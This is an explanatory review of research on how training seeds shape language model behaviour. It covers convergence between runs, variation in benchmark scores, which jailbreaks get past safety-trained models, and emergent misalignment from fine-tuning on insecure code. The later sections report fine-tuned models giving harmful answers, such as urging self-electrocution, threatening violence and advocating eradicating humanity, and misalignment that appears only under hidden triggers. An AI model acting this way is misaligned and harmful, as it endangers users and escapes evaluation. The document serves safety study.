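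| Models compared | Typical divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Two seeds of the 410-million-weight model | About 0.1 |
| Two sizes of Pythia model | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| A base model and its fine-tuned version | 0.40 |
| A model and a copy with its weights rounded to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 |

By this measure, changing the seed altered a model's predictions about a quarter as much as fine-tuning did. It also altered them less than rounding the weights, which developers routinely do to save memory. The comparison isn't controlled, because the figures for fine-tuning and rounding come from other models, many of them much larger than the Pythia ones. Still, it suggests that changing the post-training affects a language model's behavior more than changing the pretraining seed does.

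The gap between seeds is small for each byte but adds up over a text. The texts averaged 972 bytes, so 0.1 bits per byte comes to nearly 100 bits per text, far more than an observer would need to tell which of the two models wrote it. *SeedPrints* uses such differences to identify a model's seed. It reports that the random starting weights slightly bias a model's predictions even before training, and that these biases persist afterwards. However, a bias can identify a model without affecting anything its users care about.

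Two other measurements fit the finding that larger models converge more. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared how much attention the PolyPythias models gave to each part of 850 documents. Agreement between one run and the average of the other nine was 0.78 for the smallest models and about 0.94 for the two largest sizes. The abstract of a conference talk, *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, describes variants of a 1.7-billion-weight model that differed in initialization, data order or share of the data. The variants' predictions differed but became more similar as training went on.

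### Fifty small runs, two of them unstable

Van der Wal and colleagues made the PolyPythias collection by adding 45 new runs to five existing ones, one at each of five model sizes. All 50 runs used the Pile, a set of English documents totalling about 300 billion tokens. The researchers saved 154 copies of the model during each run so they could compare the runs throughout training.

The researchers found that training was highly consistent, with nearly all the runs at each size reaching similar accuracy on the tests. They also trained probes to read grammatical information, names and sentiment from the models' internal activity. This information began to appear at about step 1,000 in every size of model, and most of it had settled by about step 10,000.

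Runs with similar accuracy still gave different answers. On science questions, agreement (κ) between each run and the original peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5, which is only moderate, and stayed there until the end. The researchers suspect that agreement peaked early because the untrained models all chose the same wrong answers. Even where the larger models' word predictions were slowly becoming more alike, their answers to questions showed little sign of converging.

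The runs also varied considerably on tests of gender bias. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to small, unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models. They may be right about these tests, but Sellam and colleagues found that the pretraining seed had a real effect on gender bias in BERT.

Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model, stood out. Their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average, and their training error jumped suddenly at certain points, unlike that of the other runs. Statistics of their weights, such as average size and spread, began to differ from those of the other runs long before their test scores fell. A method that sorted these statistics into five stages of training found that both runs entered the third stage too early and never made the usual move from it to the fourth. These statistics aren't yet much use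 as a warning, because the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably.

Seed 3 is also one of the five seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues used, so it is in four of their ten pairs of runs at the largest size. Their result for that size may therefore understate how much stable runs converge. Kishino and colleagues left out both unstable runs.

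Other recipes fail more often. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained a small language model from eight seeds with what it describes as an ordinary recipe, and three of the runs failed. Their perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, was 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, while the other five scored between 19.0 and 19.7. These are failures of competence, which a developer would notice in ordinary tests. The developer would then discard the model, so such failures don't supply a second model with a different goal.

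### Scores that move with the seed

The results in *Physics of Language Models* are less reassuring. For models with 1.3 billion weights, changing the seed moved scores by up to 4% on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, 3% on yes-or-no questions and 9% on extracting facts from documents. The paper concludes that most comparisons between network designs at this scale are statistically unreliable.

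This doesn't contradict the PolyPythias result. A shift of four points is small compared with the difference between a model with 14 million weights and one with 410 million, but it can be larger than the advantage of one network design over another. All the models in *Physics of Language Models* also did little better than chance on the tasks that required combining two facts, such as a person's birth year and the statement that somebody else was born in the same year. A model at the edge of its ability may get a question right or wrong depending on the seed.

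The largest experiment of this kind supports that explanation. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, pretrained ten models with seven billion weights each. The data and its order were the same in every run, and only the initialization differed. After 210 billion tokens, the ten models scored as follows:

| Test | Questions | Average score (%) | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
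|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 |
| HellaSwag (continuing everyday scenes) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 |
| MMLU, choosing a letter | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.49 |
| MMLU, choosing the text of an answer | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.12 |

The runs varied most on the shortest tests, where a few questions can change the score. The two versions of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, contain the same questions, but in one the models choose the letter of the right answer and in the other they choose its text. On the letter version, the models did hardly better than chance (25%), and their scores varied four times as much as on the text version. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from short tests and from tasks the models have barely learned.

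The standard deviations are small, but they measure variation in total scores. Two models that each answer 70% of the questions correctly could both be right on as few as 40% of them. The moderate agreement between PolyPythias runs shows that models with equal scores can give many different answers. Total scores aren't enough to tell whether the ten larger models also differ in this way.

### The largest scale at which anyone has repeated pretraining

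Each of these ten runs took 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds on 256 graphics processors, or about 15,300 processor-hours. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports 2,730 hours on the same type of processor for a model with 410 million weights, so ten runs at that size take less processor time than two runs at seven billion weights.

No one appears to have published a larger repetition. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, whose models have at most one billion weights, cites the ten runs by Madaan and colleagues as an example of how expensive it would be to go further. *SPICE* (2026) trained models of up to 551 million weights once per configuration, and notes that other recent pretraining studies also report single runs because of the expense. Companies may have repeated larger runs without reporting it.

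The saved copies of the ten models are not public, as van der Wal and colleagues note, so outside researchers can't post-train them and compare the results. The runs were also fairly short. When Madaan and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion weights on the same mixture of data, its score on the letter version of MMLU rose suddenly at about 800 billion tokens, nearly four times the length of each of the ten runs. The variation between seeds stayed roughly constant as the ten models improved, which the researchers take as a sign that their estimates may hold for longer training. Nobody has tested whether this holds for abilities that appear suddenly.

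### From next words to goals

If larger models keep converging, and two runs of a very large recipe predict ordinary text almost identically, that would be some evidence that they'd end up with similar goals, because post-training would start from nearly the same place each time. But a base model can continue a text by an honest accountant or by a fraudster. Two base models with identical predictions could imitate the same range of characters, and post-training would still have to determine which of those characters the finished assistant resembles.

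The starting points might also be less alike than they appear. Researchers who compared the behaviour of the two copies in *Similar Models Learn Differently* beforehand would have had no reason to expect the same further training to change them by different amounts.

Two models can also disagree completely in a rare situation while their average divergence over ordinary text stays small. Suppose they make identical predictions at 999 points out of 1,000, but at the remaining point, which calls for "yes" or "no", one gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. The divergence there is about 6.5 bits, but the average over all 1,000 points is 0.0065 bits, which would normally seem too small to be a meaningful difference between runs. If the rare question is whether to report a mistake to the developer, the models would behave differently where a difference in goals matters most.

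Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs converge least on rare words, which makes this worry more serious. Rare words and rare situations both depend on sparse parts of the training data, where the seed has more influence on what the model learns. The trend towards convergence in larger models is therefore good evidence that runs will agree on common text, but weak evidence that they will agree on unusual choices. The comparison is imperfect, because a model could be unsure of an unusual surname and still behave predictably in an unusual dilemma.

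A more direct test is to pretrain several models with one recipe, give them the same post-training, and compare how they behave. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* does this with safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

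## Refusals in 150 models that share a pretraining run, only its data, or neither

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chi-Wei Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of base models with one billion weights each. It covers 25 pretraining datasets, which differ in their sources, filtering and mixing. It includes three pretraining runs per dataset, each of 100 billion tokens and differing only in the seed, for a total of 75 base models.

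The researchers gave every base model the same post-training twice, changing only the seed that sets the order of the examples, which produced 150 finished models. The post-training first used about 866,000 examples of good answers, of which about 110,800 taught the model when to refuse. It then applied preference optimization to about 378,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The published recipe they followed ends with reinforcement learning, which they left out because it adds no safety examples.

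Any two of the 150 models therefore share a pretraining run, only the pretraining data, or neither. If the data and the safety training determine which prompts a model refuses, models from different runs on the same data should refuse the same prompts after the same safety training.

### Measuring how alike two models' refusals are

Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public safety tests 20 times, giving about 9.6 million responses across all models. The researchers had removed prompts that overlapped too closely with the post-training examples. They sampled repeatedly because a language model chooses its words partly by chance, so it can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) studied this inconsistency in four other models, also with 20 responses to each prompt.

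An automatic judge, a language model called WildGuard, labelled each response as a refusal or not. The share of a model's responses that refuse a prompt is its refusal rate on that prompt, and its refusal profile is the list of these rates over all the prompts. The researchers compared two profiles by their Pearson correlation,

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (bᵢ − b̄)²]

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' refusal rates on prompt i, and ā and b̄ are their averages. It equals 1 when the rates rise and fall together exactly, and 0 when one model's rates give no linear information about the other's. (The researchers recorded how often models didn't refuse, which gives the same correlation.) Here is an invented example with four prompts:

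| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Model B refuses less often than A, but both refuse most and least on the same prompts, so their correlation is 1. Model C has the same average refusal rate as A but refuses different prompts, so its correlation with A is only 0.6.

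Twenty responses per prompt give only an estimate of a model's refusal rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, the researchers split each model's responses to every prompt into two halves and correlated the two resulting profiles. If that correlation is h, the model's reliability over all 20 responses is ρ = 2h / (1 + h). They then divided the correlation between two models by √(ρ_A × ρ_B). The twelve models they first trained on their main dataset had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.953. Pairs of these models from the same pretraining run had an average correlation of 0.930 before the correction and 0.984 after it.

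### What sharing a run adds

A prompt reliably gets past a model if the model fails to refuse it in at least nine responses out of ten. The table gives the corrected correlations for all 150 models, along with two measures based on this threshold:

| What the two models share | Correlation of refusal profiles | Chance that a prompt that reliably gets past one model also reliably gets past the other | Prompts that reliably get past one model but succeed at most one time in ten on the other |
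|---|---|---|---|
| A pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 0.0004% |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 | 60.9% | 0.2% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 0.4% |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the pretraining data as well lowered it by another 0.032. The run had a larger effect than the data in all 25 datasets. Every pair of models from the same run had a correlation of at least 0.966, while no pair from different runs on the same data exceeded 0.857.

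The correlation of 0.811 is still high, partly because stronger jailbreaks tend to work on every model. On 1,212 of the prompts, the researchers could subtract the part of each model's rates that followed from features shared by many prompts, leaving the model's response to each prompt's particular combination of features. After this subtraction, the correlation between models from one run was still 0.946, but the correlation between two runs on the same data fell from 0.772 to 0.421.

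The remainders seem to be characteristic of a run. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 runs and matched it to the model with the closest refusal profile. In all 75 cases, this was the other model from the same run. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they still found the right run 98% of the time. They identified the pretraining dataset for only 24 of 50 models when the reference profiles didn't include those models' runs.

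For a developer who wants one model to check another, the last two columns of the table matter more than the correlation. About 22% of the prompts reliably got past any one model. If the failures of two runs were independent, a prompt that got past the first would have a 22% chance of getting past the second, but the chance was actually 61%. With two runs on the same data, only about 7 of the 3,212 prompts were nearly always refused by one model but nearly always got past the other.

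Chang and colleagues also considered pairing two models so that the pair refuses a prompt whenever either model does. They predicted that pairing two pretraining runs would reduce the share of reliably successful prompts 1.5 times as much as pairing two post-trained copies of one run. The actual ratio was 1.28. A second pretraining run is therefore a somewhat better check than a second post-training run, but it takes far more computing time. The researchers' pretraining reruns each took about 745 GPU hours, compared with about 30 for post-training.

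### Which prompts and how many

The data had a larger effect when the researchers measured only how often each model failed to refuse. They averaged each model's non-refusal rates over all the prompts and divided the variance of this average across the 150 models into three parts:

| Source of the difference | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 49% | 12–70% |
| Base model, among those trained on the same data | 32% | 16–59% |
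| Post-training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

The two measures can disagree because a correlation ignores any shift that affects all prompts equally. Models A and B in the example have different averages and a correlation of 1, while A and C have the same average and a much lower correlation. Changing the pretraining data seems partly to make a model more or less likely to refuse in general, like the difference between A and B. A new run on the same data is more like the difference between A and C, because it changes which prompts the model refuses.

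The evidence about the average is weaker. The intervals for the data and the base model overlap widely, and which of them accounts for more of the variance depends on the judge. With a second automatic judge, Qwen3Guard, the base model accounted for 49% and the data for 23%. On harmless prompts, which the researchers used to check for needless refusals, the base model accounted for 72% and the data for 12%. The finding that the run affects which prompts get through more than the data does is more robust, because it held with both judges and in every group of prompts they tested.

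A developer who compares two datasets by training one model on each could therefore be wrong even about which dataset produces the higher average refusal score. In 23.4% of such comparisons, the two models ranked in the opposite order to the averages of all six models trained on each dataset. A single model's refusal score is also little help in predicting which prompts another run will fail to refuse.

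### Repeating a run from its own seed

The three DataDecide runs on each dataset have different seeds, so these comparisons don't show whether the seed itself determines a model's refusal profile. To find out, the researchers pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed, then post-trained each of these models with four seeds.

The original run and its two reruns with the same seed had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs from different seeds on the same data. If the seed determined the profile, the reruns should have been nearly as similar to the original as its own post-trained copies are to one another, at 0.985. Using the same seed closed only about 18% of the gap between 0.814 and 0.985.

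The cause is the rounding differences described earlier. In a short test of three runs started from one seed, the weights already differed by a few parts in a million after the first step, and by about 2% after 100 steps. By the end of a full run of 69,369 steps, the first rerun was 94% as far from the original as a run from a different seed, and the refusals had diverged almost as much.

The remaining 0.030 advantage from sharing a seed is uncertain. The first rerun had a correlation of 0.839 with the original, but it also correlated at 0.827 and 0.829 with the two base models from other seeds, above the average of 0.814 between different seeds. Part of its similarity to the original may therefore not come from the shared seed. On harmless prompts, reruns from the same seed were less alike on average than runs from different seeds.

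The researchers also separated the two things that the seed controls. They pretrained one new model with the initialization of the first base model and the data order of the second, and another with the reverse. Together with the two originals, these gave pairs that shared only the initialization, only the data order, or neither:

| What the two pretraining runs share | Correlation | Runs that share neither, from the same comparison |
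|---|---|---|
| Both initialization and data order | 0.844 | 0.814 |
| Only initialization | 0.822 | 0.823 |
| Only data order | 0.822 | 0.823 |

Sharing only the initialization or only the data order had no detectable effect. This is consistent with the small benefit of sharing both. Such runs begin with identical calculations and drift apart through rounding, so they may keep some similarity from their first steps. If either differs, the runs compute different updates from the first batch onwards.

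The main weakness of these comparisons is that they rest on very few base models. The researchers calculated their intervals by resampling the prompts, which shows how much the results would vary with other prompts but not with other pretraining runs. Leaving out one base model at a time gave standard errors of 0.051 for the effect of initialization and 0.040 for the effect of data order. Effects of a few hundredths could therefore have gone undetected, but an effect as large as that of sharing a complete run is unlikely.

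Chang and colleagues conclude that a refusal profile is specific to a particular pretraining run and isn't determined by the seed. They reached this interpretation after seeing the first rerun's results, but the second rerun's results were consistent with it. A developer can therefore get a new refusal profile without deliberately changing anything, because rerunning the same recipe from the same seed is nearly enough to produce one. A developer who loses a model's weights can't recover its refusals by rerunning the recipe.

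The finding by Kwok and colleagues about early disturbances concerned networks' internals, and the reruns extend it to behaviour. The reruns are also evidence against low path dependence, at least for which jailbreaks succeed, because rounding alone produced a difference that about 100 billion tokens of shared training data did not remove.

### Why post-training preserves the run's mark

Two post-trained copies of one base model refuse almost identically, although base models have had no training in when to refuse. Something in the base model must therefore shape what it learns from the safety examples. Forecasts of what was distinctive about each run's refusals, based on measurements of its base model, had almost no predictive value. A developer would therefore probably need to post-train a base model to learn which jailbreaks will work on the resulting model. *Similar Models Learn Differently*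 found the same difficulty with late branches of one pretraining run.

The difference between runs is visible inside the finished models. Researchers can estimate a model's refusal direction by subtracting its average internal activity on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. How strongly a prompt activates this direction is related to whether the model refuses. Chang and colleagues took pairs of models from different runs and, for each prompt, set the activation of this direction in one model to its level in the other. This moved the first model's refusal profile about halfway towards the second's, and nine further pairs gave nearly the same result. So part of the difference between runs lies in how strongly prompts activate each model's refusal direction.

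### The BERT result in the other direction

The near-perfect agreement between post-trained copies contrasts with earlier findings on BERT. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, pretrained five sizes of BERT with ten seeds each, then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times on each of three tasks. In judging whether one sentence implies another, copies of the largest BERT from one pretraining run, with different fine-tuning seeds, disagreed on 8.6% of the examples. When the pretraining seed differed too, they disagreed on 10.1%, so the fine-tuning seed accounted for most of the disagreement. Across tasks and model sizes, the variance due to the fine-tuning seed was two to eight times that due to the pretraining seed.

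In the refusal experiment, the pretraining run contributed about eleven times as much variance to a model's profile as the post-training seed did. Several differences between the studies could explain the reversal:

- Fine-tuning BERT on a task usually involves adding a final layer with random starting weights, as in the hundred copies that McCoy and colleagues trained. The post-training in the refusal experiment added no new weights, so its seed changed only the order of the examples.
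- Zhong and colleagues tested BERT on examples like those it was fine-tuned on, where the training had already settled most answers. Jailbreaks are designed to take a model outside the situations its safety training covered, so there is more room for other influences.
- The BERT study counted whether single answers changed, while the refusal experiment compared rates over 20 responses.

The third difference makes the two studies' headline results look further apart than they are. Suppose we sort the prompts for each refusal model into those that reliably get past it and all others. Two models from one pretraining run then disagree on 10.8% of the prompts, and two models from separate runs on the same data disagree on 17.0%. On this cruder measure, post-training alone produces most of the disagreement, as in BERT. Some of the 10.8% is noise from using only 20 responses, so the true contribution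 of post-training is smaller.

Zhong and colleagues also found that the standard deviation in overall accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, about one-fortieth of the share of individual predictions that changed. Larger BERT models varied more between fine-tuning seeds, which is evidence that not all kinds of variation shrink as models grow. The effect of model size on the refusal results is unclear. The gap between models that share a run and models that share only its data was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. But when the judge labelled whether each response was harmful, the gap grew with size, from 0.064 to 0.165.

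### Changing the safety examples

All the comparisons so far kept the post-training recipe fixed. To see how much the results depended on it, the researchers replaced the 110,800 safety examples with the same number from other public datasets. They then repeated post-training on the three base models for their main dataset.

Within the new set of models, the effect of the run was about the same as before. But two models from one pretraining run, one with the old safety examples and one with the new, had a correlation of only 0.558, much lower than the 0.814 between different runs that had the same safety examples. The researchers had predicted that it would exceed the average for different runs, and they limited their conclusion to models with the same post-training. The new examples also roughly halved the average jailbreak success rate, as scored by the judge, from 0.49 to 0.25.

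Almost all of the drop came from 2,000 prompts that shared a source with some of the original safety examples. On those prompts, the correlation across the two sets of safety examples was 0.390. On the other 1,212 prompts it was 0.821, higher than the 0.773 between different runs with the same safety examples. The safety examples have more effect than the run where they closely resemble the test, but elsewhere the run may have more. The researchers made this split after seeing the data and used three base models, so the result needs testing on other datasets. If it holds, a developer who wants models to differ in some situation could change the examples that cover it, and would need a new pretraining run only for situations the examples leave out.

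The 150 models also belong to one family, with the same architecture and post-training recipe, so they probably differ less than models built by different companies. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal rates varied less within model families than across them, even over several generations and sizes, and suggests this is because post-training objectives influence refusal more than size does. But it compared average rates, and two models with equal rates can still refuse different prompts.

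### Errors by the judge

The judge often labeled refusals as compliance. In a check of 383 responses to jailbreaks, people agreed with about 53% of its non-refusal labels. Correcting for these errors lowered the average non-refusal rate across all 150 models from 52.8% to 27.8%.

Mistakes like these could also make models from the same run look more similar than they are. Such models often write nearly identical responses, so the judge may repeat the same mistake on both. To test for this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written them. In their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher between models from the same run than between models from different runs (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). The judge's labels for the same responses gave a difference of 0.203. The run's effect therefore appears in human labels too, but the interval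 is too wide to rule out that the judge substantially exaggerates it.

### From refusals to goals

A refusal profile records only single answers. Two models may both aim to refuse harmful requests but recognize different ones, much as two maze agents might seek the same kind of object but detect different colours. Their profiles would then differ even though their goals were the same. The refusal direction result gives this some support, because part of the difference between runs came from how strongly a model registered a prompt. Runs also agreed more on harmful requests made without a jailbreak, where the safety training applied more directly. The correlation between two runs on the same data was 0.890 for these requests and 0.811 for jailbreaks.

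Models with different goals could also have almost identical refusal profiles. For example, one might refuse in order to avoid harm, and another because refusing earned reward. Telling them apart would take a test like moving the coin in CoinRun.

The post-training may also have been too mild to make copies of one base model diverge. Its seeds changed only the order of the examples, and it didn't include reinforcement learning, which has a feedback loop. The near-perfect agreement between copies may therefore not hold for models that companies train further by reinforcement learning, or for models fine-tuned on examples chosen to make them misbehave.

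## Misalignment that appears under one fine-tuning seed and not another

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can change how it behaves on subjects the examples never mention. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on coding questions answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, describe answers in which the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to get cash and argued for eradicating humanity. A copy fine-tuned on secure code didn't become misaligned.

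A model that writes bad code but is otherwise harmless fits the insecure examples as well as a generally malicious model does. One run could therefore produce a generally malicious model and another run a mostly harmless one, much as one CoinRun agent might learn to pursue the coin and another to reach the right-hand end.

Owain Evans, who helped discover the effect, gave his leading explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026). A chatbot plays the character of a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning on insecure code turns that character into someone who would write such code. The pretraining text probably contains many characters who are bad in general and very few who sabotage Python programs but are otherwise kind and honest, so the model is more likely to adopt a generally bad character. Evans says that researchers don't have a full explanation. If his is right, this is a strong inductive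 bias, and most runs should end with the same broad disposition.

### Two seeds for each model

The best-known result from Betley and colleagues came from eight questions they had selected because the answers were interesting. The misalignment rate was 20% on those eight and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) used a broader test of 240 unfinished sentences they wrote, including one about what the speaker would do if a trusted person betrayed them. After fine-tuning on secure code, one model completed that sentence by ending the friendship. After fine-tuning on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun.

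They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights. Each model completed every sentence three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. For each open model and each of two seeds, they compared a copy trained on secure code with a copy trained on insecure code:

Δ = average score after secure code − average score after insecure code

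A positive Δ means that the insecure code did more harm than fine-tuning on code in general. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as showing emergent misalignment if Δ was positive and its p-value was below 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both kinds of code had the same effect.)

GPT-4o became misaligned, as in the original study. Two of the 12 open models did so on both seeds, and three did so on only one:

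| Model | Weights (billions) | Δ on seed 100 | Δ on seed 200 | Misaligned on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) | Both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | Seed 200 only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | Seed 200 only |
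| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | Seed 200 only |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | Neither seed |

The paper's text lists six models that never showed the effect, while its summary table lists seven. The seventh, Llama-3.1-8B, has no result for seed 200, so it can't count as tested on both seeds.

The three mixed results are weak evidence that chance differences between runs determine whether a model becomes misaligned. Llama-3.1-70B missed the cut-off on seed 100 by only 0.001. Its effect of 0.99 and p-value of 0.051 imply a standard error of about 0.51. If the error on seed 200 was similar, the gap of 1.07 between the seeds has a standard error of about 0.72, so it is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. The same rough calculation gives 0.7 standard errors for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and 1.8 for Qwen3-30B-Base. All three gaps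 are below the usual threshold of 2 standard errors, so each could come from the limited number of completions, even if the two seeds produced equally misaligned models.

By this method, the clearest gap between seeds is in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the paper classifies as unaffected. Insecure code left it slightly less aligned than secure code did on one seed and slightly more aligned on the other, a gap of 2.8 standard errors. Among 11 models, chance would produce at least one gap that large about one time in twenty. The gap could also come from the secure copy, because Δ depends on both copies and some models became less aligned after secure code.

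All five affected models had the larger Δ with seed 200. If neither seed was generally worse, the chance of all five having the larger Δ with the same seed would be 1 in 16. The pattern could be a coincidence, or seed 200 might have put the examples in a more harmful order for every model. Training with a third and fourth seed would be more informative than testing on more prompts, which would only measure the same trained models more precisely.

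### A few steps can decide the result

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested copies of each model saved during the 40 steps of fine-tuning. The models usually learned to write insecure code well before they became broadly misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 first showed significant misalignment after step 8 on both seeds. Qwen3-235B showed it after step 24 on seed 100 and after step 12 on seed 200. In the three models with mixed results, it did not appear on seed 200 until after steps 28, 32 and 36.

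The mixed models therefore crossed the line just before training ended. If their seed-100 runs were heading the same way a few steps more slowly, training would have ended before they crossed it. Stopping every run at the same step can make a difference in timing look like a difference in disposition, as it could with the cheese-seeking agents that Elliott and colleagues trained. Training the seed-100 runs for longer would show whether they also become misaligned.

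*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment increased as training error fell in most of the combinations of model and data it tested. A seed that left a model with slightly higher training error could therefore also leave it slightly better aligned.

A developer could use the delay to avoid the problem by stopping training early. In five of the seven cases of misalignment, this worked while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. But a model that passes the test may still have the disposition in some form. Schreiber and Goldstein gave early-stopped copies instructions designed to draw out bad behaviour, such as telling them to be evil. Early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained copy and 21–27% for the copy trained on secure code. Early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved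 more like its copy trained on secure code.

Evans describes a similar problem with a model fine-tuned on recipes in which only the seafood dishes contained poisonous ingredients. The model gave sensible advice when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. Two runs could differ in what triggers their misalignment, and a test that missed one run's trigger would count that run as aligned.

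### Evidence that runs find the same solution

Zhang and colleagues looked for ways to teach a model the narrow task with less damage elsewhere. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using several learning schedules, which set how the size of training updates changes during a run. Some schedules shrank the updates steadily, some restarted them at a larger size, and others raised and lowered them in cycles. Large updates late in training might move a model from one solution to another.

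The researchers looked for a better solution by searching for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training error and a higher alignment score. A large alignment gap within such a pair would suggest that the better run had learned the task differently. The largest gap was small and shrank as they tested the models on more answers, as it would if most of it were sampling noise. They conclude that the runs may have reached the same solution, or different solutions that all lead to misalignment. The two possibilities are equally discouraging for a developer hoping that a second run would be safe. The experiment covered one model and one dataset, and varied the schedule rather than the seed.

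Other models also become misaligned reliably when the data is harmful enough. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from researchers at OpenAI, plots three seeds for each version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad advice in a range of fields, and reports broad misalignment across those fields. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 open models became misaligned on their test. This is partly because reckless medical advice is already close in subject to the test's questions about harm and safety. But the result also fits the pattern in the mazes, where the seed mattered most when the training data left the choice nearly balanced.

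Fine-tuning on different harmful datasets also seems to produce similar solutions inside a model. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a model with three billion weights, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. On prompts outside these fields, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the copies' answers were misaligned, respectively. Haseeb and Tahir then ranked 368 attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between places in a text, by how much each contributed to the misalignment.

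Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If each top five were a random choice, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be about 1 in 1,100. Replacing each model's five heads with the originals lowered the misalignment rate on a smaller set of prompts:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | After restoring the five heads | After restoring five random heads (average) |
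|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. Haseeb and Tahir restored the three shared heads in one model, which reduced its preference for misaligned answers, then replaced them with another model's versions. On average, this brought back between 59% and 119% of the lost preference.

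Changing the subject of the bad advice changed the outcome only modestly, which suggests that changing the seed would matter little too. The experiment didn't test this, because all three models started from the same pretrained weights and used the same fine-tuning seed. The answers used to locate the heads came from the medical model, which may have made the three models look more alike. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their result doesn't establish that the same heads would recur across independent seeds.

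### How much the seed usually matters

Seeds also change the side effects of fine-tuning on harmless data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds for a Llama model. That range reflects chance in the answers as well as differences in training, because repeated tests of one finished model also gave different scores. Fine-tuning the model on its own answers to the training questions raised harmfulness much less, so the content of the new data caused most of the increase.

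*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) describes fine-tuning meant only to make a model's answers shorter and less formal. Han then asked the model 8,139 questions about social groups that the accompanying text didn't give enough information to answer, so the right response was to say so. Across three seeds, the share of answers that followed a stereotype rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points. Only the largest increase was clearly different from zero on its own.

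Han also trained on other versions of the same answers and measured how often the model answered when it should have declined. The changes are in percentage points:

| Training answers | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original long answers | −1.39 | −1.60 | −1.60 |
| Original answers cut short | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.87 |
| Answers rewritten in the short style | +1.34 | +0.46 | +0.65 |
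| Short answers that kept their caveats and questions | −0.64 | +1.71 | −2.52 |

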